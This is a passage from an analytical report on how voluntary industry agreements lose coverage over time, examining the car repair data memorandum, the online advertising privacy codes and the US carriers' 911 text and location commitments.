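The commitment improved the telematics terms only slightly. According to GAO's summary, carmakers will provide telematics data needed for diagnosis and repair "if not otherwise available". At least two of the three conditions from 2014 remain, and in the second row of the table the manufacturer still wouldn't have to share anything. The commitment clarified that the 2014 principles apply to electric and hybrid vehicles. It also created a panel to review access problems and a working group on new vehicle technology,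 and the parties agreed to review the text every year. These arrangements could matter more in the long run than the telematics sentence, since the 2014 memorandum had regular meetings but no working group on new technology.

The repair side had changed completely since 2014.

| Year | For carmakers | For repair and parts businesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers; Association of Global Automakers | Automotive Aftermarket Industry Association; Coalition for Auto Repair Equality |
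| 2023 | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Automotive Service Association; Society of Collision Repair Specialists |

The Auto Care Association, formerly the Automotive Aftermarket Industry Association, had backed the 2014 memorandum, but it rejected the 2023 commitment and continued to campaign for a federal law. The Automotive Service Association, which had made the 2002 understanding, signed the 2023 commitment.

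The memorandum could be amended only if all four parties agreed, so the carmakers couldn't change its text without the Auto Care Association's consent. They didn't need that consent to add a separate promise with other groups alongside the memorandum, which is layering in Hacker's terms. The amendment rule protected the old wording, but it gave the repair side no power to insist on better wording or to block a weaker update made outside the memorandum.

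It is hard to judge the commitment by who signed it. The Auto Care Association wanted a statute, and endorsing a voluntary agreement would have weakened its case. The Automotive Service Association had preferred agreements with carmakers for two decades. Both groups acted roughly as we would expect from their histories, whatever they thought of the new telematics wording.

### What GAO found

GAO's study is the best independent evidence on how the agreements have worked. GAO staff interviewed 51 organisations and businesses, including eight carmakers and, from the independent repair side, ten associations and four shops. They also searched more than 260,000 safety complaints to the federal regulator for signs of repair problems, and read all 238 complaints that shops and others made between December 2020 and June 2023 to the industry body that handles disputes.

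Most of the carmakers and independent repairers said independent shops had generally had what they needed since 2014. All eight carmakers sold repair information and their own diagnostic tools to independents. But nine of the 14 independent interviewees described limits, often with particular brands. For example, one technician's third-party tool couldn't access the tyre pressure system, and a shop owner had trouble programming new parts.

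The carmakers said that almost all model year 2023 vehicles sold in the country sent them some data wirelessly. But all eight said nobody needed this telematics data to diagnose or repair a car, because the diagnostic socket still supplied everything necessary. Eleven of the 14 independent interviewees agreed. Six carmakers said they gave dealers no access to telematics data. The other two gave dealers some access and independent shops a similar amount.

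These answers count against the view that carmakers had already used the clause to shut out independent shops. They also show that there was little for the exception to apply to, because the first condition fails if dealers receive nothing and the third fails if the socket supplies everything.

The independents were more worried about the future. Ten of the 14 thought that carmakers could use wireless data to direct customers to dealers. A carmaker can do this by sending the owner a message, without giving dealers any data, so the finding about the six carmakers does not resolve this concern. Eight worried that carmakers might stop sharing data because the agreements were voluntary. The carmakers said they would continue to provide the data even if it was no longer available through the socket.

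GAO's evidence is limited. Its interviewees, who included only four shops, were not a representative sample. Its staff could not tell from most complaints whether access was the problem, so they didn't count the relevant ones. Carmakers had an interest in describing their conduct favorably, and several of the associations were campaigning for or against legislation at the time.

Independent shops' revenue grew by about 43% between 2014 and 2022, while dealers' revenue from service and parts grew by 45%. If both figures are right, independent revenue fell by only a little over 1% relative to that of dealers (1.43 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.986). The two figures come from different trade associations, so even that small difference may not be real. They fit poorly with the warning in *Testimony of Bill Hanvey* (Hanvey, 2026), in which the Auto Care Association's president told a House subcommittee that the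 independent trade would "cease to exist in any meaningful way" without the REPAIR Act.

But his warning was about the future, which is hard to predict from revenue up to 2022. Independent shops do much of their work on older cars, so most of the cars behind that revenue were built before wireless data became nearly universal. If owners of connected cars do go to dealers more often, the effect on total revenue could take a decade to become obvious.

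In a more recent survey, from 2026, the campaigners Wiens and colleagues found that 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they couldn't get or couldn't afford the software tools. Shops with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even if the figure is accurate, much of it concerns software that a mechanic uses with a cable, which the 2014 text does cover. A shop that can't afford this software may have a case that the price isn't "fair and reasonable", but the problem would then be that manufacturers aren't complying with the agreement. The survey is therefore of little use for judging whether the telematics clause has reduced coverage.

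### Congress returns to the 2014 text

The version of the REPAIR Act introduced in February 2025 went well beyond the national agreements. Bigelow and Wilson explain that it would have required carmakers to give owners and the shops they chose the same data as dealers, at the same time and by the same method, including wirelessly if the car had a wireless link. Simultaneous access would have addressed the advantage dealers had in being able to call the owner before the car reached a workshop.

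In May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee replaced this with something much narrower. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would require carmakers to comply with sections 1 to 5 of the 2014 text and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, penalise those that didn't. Section 2 contains the telematics exclusion, so that would also become federal law.

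The bill would raise coverage by applying to every manufacturer of vehicles up to 14,000 pounds, including those that never signed an agreement. A carmaker could no longer escape by withdrawing. In the formula from the first section, the signatories' share would in effect become 1. With the invented figures used there, coverage would rise from 0.28 to 0.40 (1.00 × 0.40), still less than half of what it was at signing, because the bill does not change the wording. Compliance would probably improve too, since the FTC could act where the dispute panel could only give an opinion.

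The bill would also make the 2014 memorandum harder to update, because the FTC could enforce the original text but not any later changes. If the parties agreed on better terms for wireless data, those terms would remain voluntary. Under the bill, the FTC would have four years to study and report on practices that restrict wireless access. If Congress passed it in 2027, the report could arrive as late as 2031, 17 years after the memorandum.

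Reactions followed each group's interests fairly closely. NADA, the car dealers' association, urged Congress to adopt the committee's version instead of the original bill. The Auto Care Association (2026) said the committee's version "falls short", but welcomed the FTC's new powers and the inclusion of heavy trucks, which have a separate 2015 agreement. The association had signed the same passenger-vehicle text 12 years earlier. The bill's sponsor, Neal Dunn, wanted it strengthened before a vote of the full House, according to CBT News' *House committee advances amended REPAIR Act as part of vehicle modernization package*. In late August 2026, Bigelow and Wilson were unsure whether the bill would find enough support before the session ended.

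### How much coverage was lost?

When GAO did its interviews, the 2014 memorandum still covered nearly all the data an independent shop needed once a car was in the workshop. Carmakers were also sending that data wirelessly, but it was still available through the socket. The memorandum therefore lost little coverage of this data in its first ten years. If carmakers do remove data from the socket, the exception should limit the loss, at least where they pass the data on to dealers.

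The loss is considerable for fair competition in repair work. Nearly every new car now sends data that its manufacturer can use to learn of a fault, contact the owner and suggest a dealer before any independent shop knows about it. The memorandum covers almost none of this use, and the 2023 commitment does not seem to change that. Carmakers can therefore keep every promise in both texts while their advantage grows with each model year. Although the parties chose the exclusion knowingly, this is still drift, because the same words now exclude much more than they did in 2014.

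The second measure seems closer to what the repair groups wanted from an agreement, which was to be able to compete with dealers. But nobody has yet shown that the loss has significantly reduced independent shops' business. The remaining coverage depends heavily on carmakers continuing to supply the socket.

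## Did online advertising's privacy codes keep up with new ways of tracking people?

The car repair memorandum has had the same text since 2014, but online advertising companies have revised their privacy code several times since 2000. Their code is therefore a better test of whether regular revision prevents a loss of coverage. These companies place ads on other firms' websites and use data about visitors to choose which ads to show. Their trade association, the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), worked out its first code in talks with the FTC and the Department of Commerce and wrote the later versions itself.

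### How cookies and opt-out cookies work

A cookie is a small file that a server stores in a person's browser. The browser sends the file back whenever it contacts that server again. When someone opens a page with an ad network's ads, the browser contacts the network's server as well as the website's, and the network stores a cookie containing a unique number. If the person then visits another site that uses the same network, the browser sends back the number, and the network adds the visit to its record for that number.

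In an FTC example from 2000, a man looks at golf bags on one site and searches for Hawaii on another. A week later, a news site shows him an ad for golf holidays in Hawaii. The advertising network doesn't need to know his name to target him this way.

An opt-out cookie uses the same mechanism to stop the targeting. The person visits the NAI's website and selects some or all of its members. Each selected company stores a cookie in the browser that records the person's refusal. When the browser sends this cookie back, the company is supposed to stop building a profile, though it can still collect data for purposes such as counting how many ads it has shown.

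An opt-out lasted only as long as the cookie that stored it. The measurement firm comScore studied about 400,000 US computer users in December 2006 and found that roughly 31% cleared their cookies within a month. Anyone who cleared cookies to protect their privacy also erased their opt-outs, so the ad networks could start tracking them again. A person also had to opt out separately on every browser and computer.

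### The agreement of July 2000

In *Online Profiling* (2000), a report to Congress, the FTC's commissioners praised the NAI's principles and estimated that its members made up over 90% of the industry by revenue and ads served. A majority still asked Congress for a law to back up the principles, because no voluntary code could bind the other 10%, new entrants or companies that left. The law they proposed, which Congress never passed, would have been written in technologically neutral terms and would have let regulators approve industry codes that met its standards. Commissioner Orson Swindle objected in his dissent that the majority could not identify the companies in the remaining 10%, and he feared that a law would discourage industries from regulating themselves.

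Chris Hoofnagle later reposted the NAI's text in *Add "Marketing" to list of permitted uses in Compliance document*, a message to an internet standards group. Its scope clause covers the use of data "collected over time and across Web pages" to predict people's preferences and choose ads for them on the Web. The clause describes a purpose and does not mention cookies, so it should apply to any method of tracking people across websites. But the opt-out the companies offered was a cookie.

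By 2007, companies could recognise a browser without an ordinary cookie. Adobe's Flash software, which most computers used to play web video, could store an identifier in a folder separate from ordinary cookies. People who cleared their cookies usually left these "Flash cookies" behind. A company could also attach a unique tag to a file in the browser's cache, where it keeps copies of pages and images. The browser sent the tag back when it checked whether its copy was up to date.

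In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a study for the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) concluded that the code had failed in four ways. The last column of the table shows whether each failure concerns coverage or compliance.

| Failure | Main evidence | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The opt-out cookie was unreliable | On some common combinations of browser and operating system, more than half of attempts to set the cookies failed | Mostly compliance |
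| The code ignored new methods | Companies were using Flash cookies, cache tags and mobile ads, but the text had not changed since 2000 | Coverage, through the wording |
| Few companies belonged | Full membership fell from 12 to two before recovering to eight | Coverage, through the signatories |
| Enforcement was weak and opaque | TRUSTe, the outside enforcer, gradually stopped publishing complaint figures and was itself an associate member in 2005 | Compliance |

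Dixon reconstructed the membership from archived copies of the NAI's website. The NAI had 12 full members in November 2000, five a year later and only two in 2002 and 2003. Full membership was back up to eight by November 2006. The NAI also had 17 associate members in both 2005 and 2006, but they did not have to follow the code.

These figures show that many companies left, but not how much coverage the NAI lost. Coverage depends on how much tracking each member does, and DoubleClick, a member throughout, was far larger than most of the others. Dixon doubted that the NAI had ever represented a majority of the industry, while the FTC had put its share at over 90%. They may have measured different things. The FTC counted revenue and ads, whereas Dixon relied partly on an industry expert who counted about ten full members among at least 50 companies.

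It is also debatable whether the code's wording failed to cover newer tracking methods. Dixon argued that a company could track people with Flash cookies and still comply, because the NAI's opt-out applied only to ordinary cookies. But under the code, members promised to let people opt out of profiling across websites, whatever technology was used. On that reading, a member that kept profiling people through Flash cookies after they opted out would have broken its promise. Dixon did not know whether any members used Flash cookies, so her study doesn't show that they were breaking the code.

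The study better supports the claim that the opt-out itself had become less useful. As more tracking methods worked without cookies, an opt-out cookie blocked a smaller share of them, even when it worked perfectly. This drift affected the opt-out tool more than it affected the scope clause.

### The 2008 rewrite

The FTC returned to the subject with a workshop in November 2007, and its staff proposed principles for self-regulation the following month. The NAI released a new code on 16 December 2008, at least partly in response, according to WilmerHale's *NAI Releases Behavioral Advertising Self-Regulatory Principles*.

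NAI (2008) described the new code as "technology-neutral". A footnote explained that companies using Flash cookies or any other tool to track a browser had to give people equivalent notice and choice, which settled the argument over the 2000 wording. Another footnote limited the code to advertising delivered through a web browser on any suitable device, so it covered websites that people opened on a phone but not apps, although Apple had opened its App Store five months earlier.

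In 2009 Ashkan Soltani and colleagues found Flash cookies on more than half of the 100 most popular US websites. On some sites, the Flash cookie restored an ordinary cookie that the user had deleted. The study shows how common Flash cookies had become, but not how many NAI members broke the code. The researchers counted websites, most of which did not belong to the NAI, and many sites used Flash cookies for harmless purposes such as remembering a video player's volume.

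The NAI's own compliance report for 2010, which covered 34 companies, is more direct evidence. It found that most met their obligations but some had broken the rules on "non-cookie technologies". Before the NAI rewrote its code, those companies could have argued that it did not apply to such methods, but afterwards the same conduct was plainly a breach. Widening a code's coverage can therefore make compliance look worse even if companies behave no differently.

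### The AdChoices study

Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011), in *AdChoices?*, checked whether the NAI's 66 members were keeping their promises. They also checked compliance with the rules of the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an umbrella group that included the NAI. The DAA required a notice on pages with behavioural ads, which are based on a person's past activity across different websites. The notice could be a small icon that linked to more information and an opt-out.

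The researchers visited 400 pages, four on each of the 100 most popular US websites. They excluded ads that seemed to match the page, such as drug ads on a medical site. That left 164 pages that had other ads and where at least one NAI member was collecting data. Only 35% of these pages had the required notice. The researchers could not tell for certain which ads were behavioural, but industry estimates put the share at about 80%, so non-behavioural ads, which are exempt, probably don't explain all the missing notices.

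Members did better on their own websites. Fifty-five of the 66, or 83%, posted the details about their data and the opt-out that both groups required, and the further details that only the NAI required. The DAA also required members to state that they followed its principles, but only one did. Some of these failures may have been temporary, because the DAA had launched its programme only five months earlier and the researchers saw compliance with the notice rule rising.

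These are all compliance problems, since the rules covered the pages and companies in question.

The researchers also found a problem that is harder to classify, because it was caused by a browser feature meant to protect privacy and not by a change in the companies' conduct. Apple's Safari browser blocked cookies from companies whose sites the user had not visited. If someone had visited an ad network's own site, the network could set a tracking cookie and then follow that person elsewhere. But when the researchers tried to opt out through the NAI's page, Safari blocked the opt-out cookies of several companies that were already tracking them.

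We could call this non-compliance, because members had promised a working opt-out. It is also a form of drift, because the tool stopped working for Safari users when the technology around it changed. The NAI later redesigned its opt-out page to work in browsers that blocked such cookies.

### Apps, fingerprints and linked devices

In February 2012 the NAI set up a working group to revise the code again. It published a draft for public comment in March 2013 and approved the final text that May. By then, according to NAI (2013), the association had more than 90 members.

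The new code had a separate category for data that a company could reasonably link to a particular computer or device, even without the owner's name, as Ad Law Access' *NAI Releases Updated Code of Conduct for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2013) explains. This partly answered one of Dixon's complaints, that the old definition of personal information missed data that let companies follow someone consistently without knowing who they were. The 2013 code did not treat such data as personal information, so companies generally only had to offer an opt-out. The code also brought the NAI's requirements into line with the DAA's principles.

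The NAI published a separate code for mobile apps in 2013 and began enforcing an updated version in 2016, according to its *Code of Conduct* page. Apps don't share cookies the way websites in a browser do, so ad companies use a mobile advertising identifier, a number that the phone's operating system makes available to every app. A company whose software is in both a weather app and a game can use this number to connect a person's activity in the two. Apple introduced its version of the identifier in 2012.

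Browser fingerprinting was harder to regulate. A website can read details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts. Few people have the same combination of these details, so a company can use it to recognise a browser without storing anything on the computer. In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tested about 470,000 browsers and found that more than 80% had a unique fingerprint.

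The Network Advertising Initiative's (NAI) 2008 code already covered fingerprinting, because it applied to "any other tools" for tracking a browser. But it did not explain how someone could opt out of a method that left no file on their device. The NAI published guidance on this in May 2015. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2015), the guidance applied the code's notice and choice requirements to fingerprinting. NAI staff began to enforce an updated version of the guidance on 17 April 2017.

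NAI (2017) required members that used tracking methods other than ordinary cookies to disclose them and offer an opt-out. If browser settings could not block the method, a member also had to let people stop future data collection or disconnect the old data from their browser. Members had to give NAI staff some way to check that the opt-out worked. Anyone can inspect a browser to see whether a company has set an ordinary cookie, but a company calculates a fingerprint on its own servers, so outsiders need its cooperation to check for one. The need for cooperation may explain part of the delay.

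The fingerprinting guidance did not apply to cross-device tracking, in which a company works out that a phone and a laptop belong to the same person, for example because the person signs in to the same account on both. An opt-out under the guidance needed to cover only the browser where the person made it, so it might not affect a linked phone. The NAI covered linked devices in separate guidance, and the 2018 code, which combined the web and app codes, referred to that separate guidance.

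The 2020 code extended the rules to some offline data used to target ads, such as store purchases, and required consent for more uses of precise location. Phone companies had their own guidelines for the location data they held. By then, the NAI's rules covered all the main ways its members tracked people across other companies' websites and apps.

### How long did the code take to catch up?

Each method had two delays, one before the NAI's text covered it and another before the NAI enforced a specific rule. The second column lists dates of early reports or milestones because there is no agreed date when each method became widespread.

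| Method | Early evidence | Text covered it | Delay | NAI applied specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash cookies | Press report, May 2005 | December 2008, at the latest | About 3½ years | By the 2010 compliance report |
| Browser fingerprinting | Eckersley's test, 2010 | December 2008 | None | April 2017 |
| Mobile advertising identifiers | Apple's launch, 2012 | 2013 | About 1 year | 2016 |
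| Cross-device tracking | FTC workshop, November 2015 | By January 2018 | About 2 years | By January 2018 |

The delay for mobile identifiers looks short only because we counted from 2012, when companies already had other ways to track people in apps. If we count from the App Store's opening in 2008, the code took five years to cover apps. The delay for cross-device tracking is probably also an underestimate, since the FTC is unlikely to have held a workshop on a brand-new practice.

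Fingerprinting shows that broad wording alone is not enough. The NAI's code covered the method before Eckersley showed how well it worked, but NAI staff did not start to enforce detailed rules until seven years after his test. Wording that isn't tied to a particular technology can keep new tracking methods from falling outside a code, but someone still has to design an opt-out for each method and a way to check it.

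The NAI argues that it needs practical experience with a technology before it can write good rules, and that a voluntary code can respond faster than legislation. The comparison with Congress is fair, since Congress never passed the law the FTC requested in 2000, while the NAI made major revisions to its code in 2008, 2013 and 2020, with smaller updates in between.

The NAI did not revise its code in the first eight years, even as new tracking methods spread. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of privacy self-regulation, notes that the NAI updated its standards only after the FTC's interest returned. This timing fits the models in which firms improve a promise when a law seems more likely. The models explain the later revisions less well, because regulators and legislators remained interested in tracking for much of the following decade. It is therefore hard to tell whether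 the NAI was responding to them or had become better at maintaining its code.

The NAI code covered companies that tracked people across other firms' websites, but it still did not apply when a company used data from its own site to target ads there. Komanduri and colleagues pointed out that people who had opted out of a company's tracking might not expect it to continue on the company's own pages. As more advertising moves to large platforms that collect their own data, the code covers less of the activity that worries people, whatever technology NAI members use.

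### What stands in 2026

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) stopped enforcing its code on 1 July 2023 while it wrote a replacement that fitted new state privacy laws. The replacement took effect on 1 February 2025, so the NAI enforced no code for 19 months.

*Network Advertising Initiative Principles & Self-Regulatory Framework* (2024) has the broadest technical scope of any version. It applies to exchanges of personal data for advertising, whether through cookies, direct transfers between servers or any other method. However, NAI members have to offer people a choice only where "applicable laws" already require one. All the earlier codes promised an opt-out, whatever the law in a person's state.

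When the framework came out, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. Some of those laws, including Tennessee's and Iowa's, did not appear to give people a right to refuse ads based on data without their names attached. In those states, and in the 31 without such a law, NAI membership alone no longer obliges a company to offer an opt-out from these ads.

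This loss came from a revision and had little to do with technology. The NAI added more methods to the scope clause but required less of members for the methods it covered. Anyone who read only the scope clause would wrongly conclude that the promise had become stronger.

Whether people are worse off without the code depends on where they live. The NAI's president, Leigh Freund, told MediaPost that the group did not want to be "a 51st state law". State laws can bind companies that never joined the NAI, and regulators can enforce them. People in states with strong laws may therefore be better protected than they were under the code, while people in other states have lost a promise that no law has replaced.

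The NAI also closed its cookie and email opt-out tools on 15 September 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-out Tools*, 2025). It now offers a browser extension for Global Privacy Control, a signal that sends the user's preference to every website. In May 2026 the NAI announced the results of its first reviews under the framework, which covered more than 70 members (NAI, 2026). Reviewers check that members have a privacy notice and a process for handling opt-outs, but much of their advice is non-binding.

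### Two efforts that ended differently

The Individual Reference Services Group dissolved in September 2001, before its rules could become badly outdated. Fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or locating people, including the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian, had announced the group in June 1997. They promised to restrict access to non-public information, and the FTC recommended giving them a chance to show that this worked.

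The industry group said that a 1999 financial privacy law had made its principles unnecessary. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* rejects this explanation because the law applied to financial institutions and had passed almost two years before the agreement ended. It cites reports from the time that members no longer feared regulation and did not want to keep paying for the group. The law may have mattered more than the Forum acknowledges, since credit bureaus get much of their data from banks. Either way, coverage fell to zero because the companies ended the agreement, and there is no sign that new technology was the cause.

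Companies never reached an agreement on Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent a short message with every request asking websites not to track the user. Unlike an opt-out cookie, the setting remained when people cleared their cookies, and it did not depend on a list of companies. Firefox and Internet Explorer had added it by early 2011, with support from the FTC's chairman. But it had no effect unless the companies that received the message chose to act on it.

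A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the Web, tried to define what those companies should do. Privacy advocates wanted the companies to stop collecting most data about people's activity across websites. Advertisers wanted to keep using it for many purposes, and one participant proposed adding marketing to the permitted uses. Hoofnagle replied, perhaps ironically, by offering the NAI's 12-year-old principles as an established model.

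The NAI had avoided this dispute by letting its members define opting out differently. Komanduri and colleagues found that 58 of the 66 members gave a definition on their websites. Twenty-seven said they would collect less data, collect none or stop tracking the person, while 31 promised only to stop showing targeted ads. A single signal for every company needed one definition, but the working group closed in January 2019 without a standard that the advertising industry was willing to follow. Companies could therefore ignore the signal without breaking any promise.

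## What became of US phone companies' agreements on emergency calls and location data?

US phone companies have less freedom than advertising companies, which could rewrite their privacy code or stop enforcing it without anyone's permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone companies and can turn their voluntary promises into binding rules. It did this with two promises about 911, the US emergency number, one on text messages and the other on locating callers who are indoors. A third set of promises, about sharing the location of customers' phones, stayed voluntary.

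### Texting 911

In December 2012 AT&T, Sprint Nextel, T-Mobile and Verizon agreed to let people text 911. They made the agreement with APCO and NENA, two associations that represent the people who run 911 call centres. The FCC (2012) said the agreement would reach over 90% of the country's wireless customers.

The carriers promised to be able to deliver texts to 911 by 15 May 2014. After that, they would start service within six months for any call centre that asked, provided it was ready to receive texts and its state or local authority approved. They would do so even if governments did not reimburse them. According to *Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai*, they also promised that from 30 June 2013 anyone whose text to 911 failed would get an automatic reply.

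The carriers promised a text-to-911 service "limited to the capabilities of the existing SMS service" on the customer's home network, as quoted in *Facilitating the Deployment of Text-to-911 and Other Next Generation 911 Applications* (2014), the FCC order that later made text-to-911 compulsory. SMS is the carriers' own text service, so the promise did not cover apps that send messages over the internet. It also did not cover customers roaming on another carrier's network.

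The carriers clearly faced a threat of regulation. The FCC's chairman had challenged the industry to act the year before, and about a week after the carriers signed, the FCC proposed rules that built on their agreement.

All four carriers kept their promise to support texts to 911 by May 2014. By August, though, only 121 of the country's several thousand call centres were ready to receive them. The call centres had not promised to accept texts, so most people still couldn't text 911.

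Messaging apps were meanwhile replacing SMS, and AT&T told the FCC in 2014 that they already carried more messages than SMS did. If the signatories served 90% of customers and apps carried half of all messages, the agreement covered about 45% of messages (0.90 × 0.50).

That figure overstates the practical loss, since nearly every phone with a messaging app can also send an SMS. The FCC was more worried that a deaf person who always used an app might not know that SMS could reach 911, or might lose time looking for it in an emergency. In one Texas market study, about a third of people believed they could already text 911.

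In January 2014 the FCC tried to widen the agreement by urging other carriers and app companies to make similar commitments. None did, and in August it adopted a rule.

| | 2012 agreement | 2014 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | The four largest carriers | All mobile carriers, and apps that can exchange texts with nearly any US phone number |
| **Ready by** | 15 May 2014 | 31 December 2014 |
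| **Service to a call centre** | Within six months of a request | Within six months of a request, or by 30 June 2015 if later |
| **Left out** | Roaming and all apps | Closed apps, devices that can't use a mobile network, and satellite and in-flight services |

The order covered much more than the agreement, but it did not cover closed apps such as WhatsApp, whose users can message only other people on the same app. It therefore addressed only part of the shift away from SMS. The FCC put off a decision on roaming.

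The agreement made this rule easier to write. The FCC cited the four carriers' progress as evidence that the service was feasible, and their willingness to pay for it as a sign that the cost was manageable. Smaller carriers could also use systems that suppliers had built for the large ones. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, voluntary action weakens a regulator's reason to push for a law, but here the FCC adopted a wider rule only 20 months after the carriers signed.

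The signatories had little reason to resist the rule. The FCC considered exempting them but decided this was unnecessary, because their existing obligations were consistent with it. A company that has already paid to keep a promise may also gain when a regulator imposes the same cost on its rivals, and AT&T supported including the apps, which competed with its own text service.

### Finding a caller indoors

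By 2014, even the FCC's binding rules on locating callers had fallen behind changes in how people used phones. The FCC adopted the first rules in 1996 and still checked carriers' performance outdoors, although satellite positioning works poorly inside buildings. People were also giving up their landlines. In *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2015), the FCC noted that the share of homes with only mobile phones rose from 15.8% at the end of 2007 to 44% in the first half of 2014. A carrier could pass every outdoor test while ambulance crews struggled to find a growing number of callers indoors.

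In February 2014 the FCC proposed accuracy targets for indoor calls and invited the industry to suggest an alternative. The four large carriers, APCO and NENA responded with a plan called the Roadmap, which took effect on 14 November, according to APCO (2014). Its targets were weaker than the FCC's. After critics and FCC staff objected, the carriers strengthened the plan, and in January 2015 the FCC adopted much of it as a rule.

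| | FCC proposal, February 2014 | Roadmap, November 2014 | FCC rule, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as success** | Location within 50 metres | Satellite location, a full address, or another method capable of 50 metres | Location within 50 metres, or a full address |
| **After 2 years** | 67% of indoor calls | 40% of all calls | 40% of all calls |
| **After 3 years** | No separate target | 50% of all calls | 50% of all calls |
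| **After 5 years** | 80% of indoor calls | 75% of calls over 4G | 70% of all calls |
| **After 6 years** | No separate target | 80% of calls over 4G | 80% of all calls |

The original Roadmap counted any satellite location as a success, regardless of its accuracy, but the FCC's rule required the location to be within 50 metres of the caller.

Critics also objected that the Roadmap counted indoor and outdoor calls together. If 64% of calls come from indoors, a figure one campaign group gave the FCC, and carriers locate 95% of outdoor callers, they could meet the two-year target by locating 9% of indoor callers. To meet the final target of 80%, they would have to locate about 72% of them. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, replied that indoor calls were too numerous for carriers to hide poor results, which is largely true of the final target but not of the two-year one.

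#### The address database

Coordinates within 50 metres may not identify the right building, let alone the right flat. The Roadmap's preferred answer was a "dispatchable location", which means a street address plus the floor, room or flat number. To supply it, the carriers promised a National Emergency Address Database. Suppose someone on the ninth floor of a block of flats calls 911. The system would work like this:

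1. Before any emergency, someone registers the Wi-Fi router in flat 9C. The database stores the router's unique hardware number with the address, once a check has confirmed that the address is valid.
2. When the person calls 911, the phone turns on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and picks up the numbers of nearby routers and beacons.
3. The phone sends those numbers to the carrier, which looks them up in the database.
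4. The carrier compares the address it finds with other evidence, such as the phone's approximate coordinates.
5. The call centre sees the street address and "flat 9C" on its screen.

The phone does not need to connect to the router, so a neighbour's router would work. But the database must have an up-to-date entry for at least one router or beacon within range. If someone moved house and took their router along, an ambulance could go to the old address.

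The system therefore needed many entries. A carrier that relied on it to meet the FCC's rule on vertical location needed one entry for every four people in each market, or a million entries in a city region of four million. One supplier estimated that the country had about 126 million Wi-Fi access points, 86 million of them in homes. The carriers controlled few of these and depended on building owners, businesses and households for the rest.

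NENA (2015) expected the database to open in November 2017. CTIA's *Wireless Industry Announces Latest Step Toward Enhancing Mobile 911 Location Services* (2016) said West's Safety Services would build and run the database, and called the database "a critical element" of the industry's work on 911. On 14 February 2020, the company set up to manage the database told the FCC that it had shut down.

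The two associations that had negotiated the Roadmap gave different accounts of the failure. APCO's *Wireless Industry Abandons National Emergency Address Database* called the decision "a broken promise". It said that tests in 2018 had shown the basic idea worked, but that the industry had failed to reach agreements with businesses that held Wi-Fi data. NENA blamed logistical problems and poor test results, and said it had doubted the idea from the start. Both accounts could be right, since a database can return correct addresses for the routers it contains but still perform badly if it contains too few.

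#### Location from the phone itself

Google and Apple could avoid the shortage of entries because they already kept their own databases of Wi-Fi locations for services such as maps. A phone could calculate its position from this data, satellite signals and its own sensors, then send the coordinates with a 911 call. Nobody had to register a router, and the companies could improve the method through software updates.

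By July 2020 Google's emergency service was on most Android phones and Apple's was on most iPhones, according to the FCC's order in the Federal Register (2020). These services probably made the database easier to abandon, because carriers now had a cheaper way to meet the FCC's targets, though neither APCO nor NENA said that the services had caused it to close.

The carriers' promise to build the database was voluntary, but the targets were not. NENA says that it had insisted on other guarantees in 2014 because it doubted the database would work. The FCC's rule let carriers supply either a full address or coordinates, and required them to develop a standard for vertical location. When the database closed, several obligations remained:

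- the target of locating 80% of all wireless 911 calls to within 50 metres, or by a full address, six years after the rule took effect
- vertical location within 3 metres for 80% of calls from capable phones, as measured in tests, in the 25 largest markets by April 2021 and the 50 largest by April 2023.

The July 2020 order extended the vertical requirement to the whole country, with a deadline of April 2025 and an extra year for smaller carriers. It also required carriers to provide a full address from January 2022 whenever technically feasible and cost-effective.

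The large carriers had asked for easier terms, under which they would offer vertical location nationwide at once but meet the 3-metre standard for only 50% of calls in 2021, rising to 80% in 2025. They argued that phone-based services would help more people than a more accurate system limited to big cities. The FCC replied that call centres would ignore information that was wrong half the time, and that firefighters could lose minutes searching the wrong floor. It also pointed out that the focus on the largest markets had come from the carriers' own Roadmap. More than 84% of the areas where buildings averaged at least three storeys were in the top 50 markets.

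The binding deadline did not guarantee compliance either. In June 2021, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon settled FCC investigations into whether they had met the first vertical target. Each paid $100,000 and agreed to start sending vertical location information nationwide within days.

Even a carrier that meets the standard may not identify the right floor. A phone 19.5 metres above the street in a building with 3-metre storeys is on the seventh floor, but an error of 3 metres either way could put it anywhere from the sixth to the eighth. Carriers also report height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the call centre needs to know the height of the ground to work out the floor.

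TLP's *FCC Adopts FNPRM Aimed at Improving 911 Location Accuracy* (2025) describes a proposal to make carriers report height above the ground instead. Inside Towers' *FCC Votes on Rules to Improve Wireless 911 Caller Location Accuracy* reports that the FCC credited the existing rules with "significant improvements", but that public safety authorities still questioned how precise the vertical data was and how carriers tested it.

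APCO was right that the carriers broke their promise to build the database. The loss was smaller than it would have been under a purely voluntary plan, because the carriers still had to locate callers by some other means. But coordinates can only bring an ambulance crew to the building and perhaps within a floor of the caller, while the database was supposed to direct them to the caller's door.

### Consent to share a phone's location

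CTIA issued guidelines on location services in 2008 and revised them in 2010. It wrote them for the industry without negotiating with an outside group, so they are closer to the advertising companies' later privacy codes than to the two 911 agreements.

The guidelines required a company that offered a location service to tell users how it would use and share their location, and to get their consent. The company had to be able to show that users had consented, and users could withdraw consent at any time. The guidelines did not prescribe a form of consent, so it could be implied if someone asked for a service that obviously needed a location, such as a list of nearby restaurants. A pre-ticked box or a clause buried in a long privacy policy would not ordinarily be enough.

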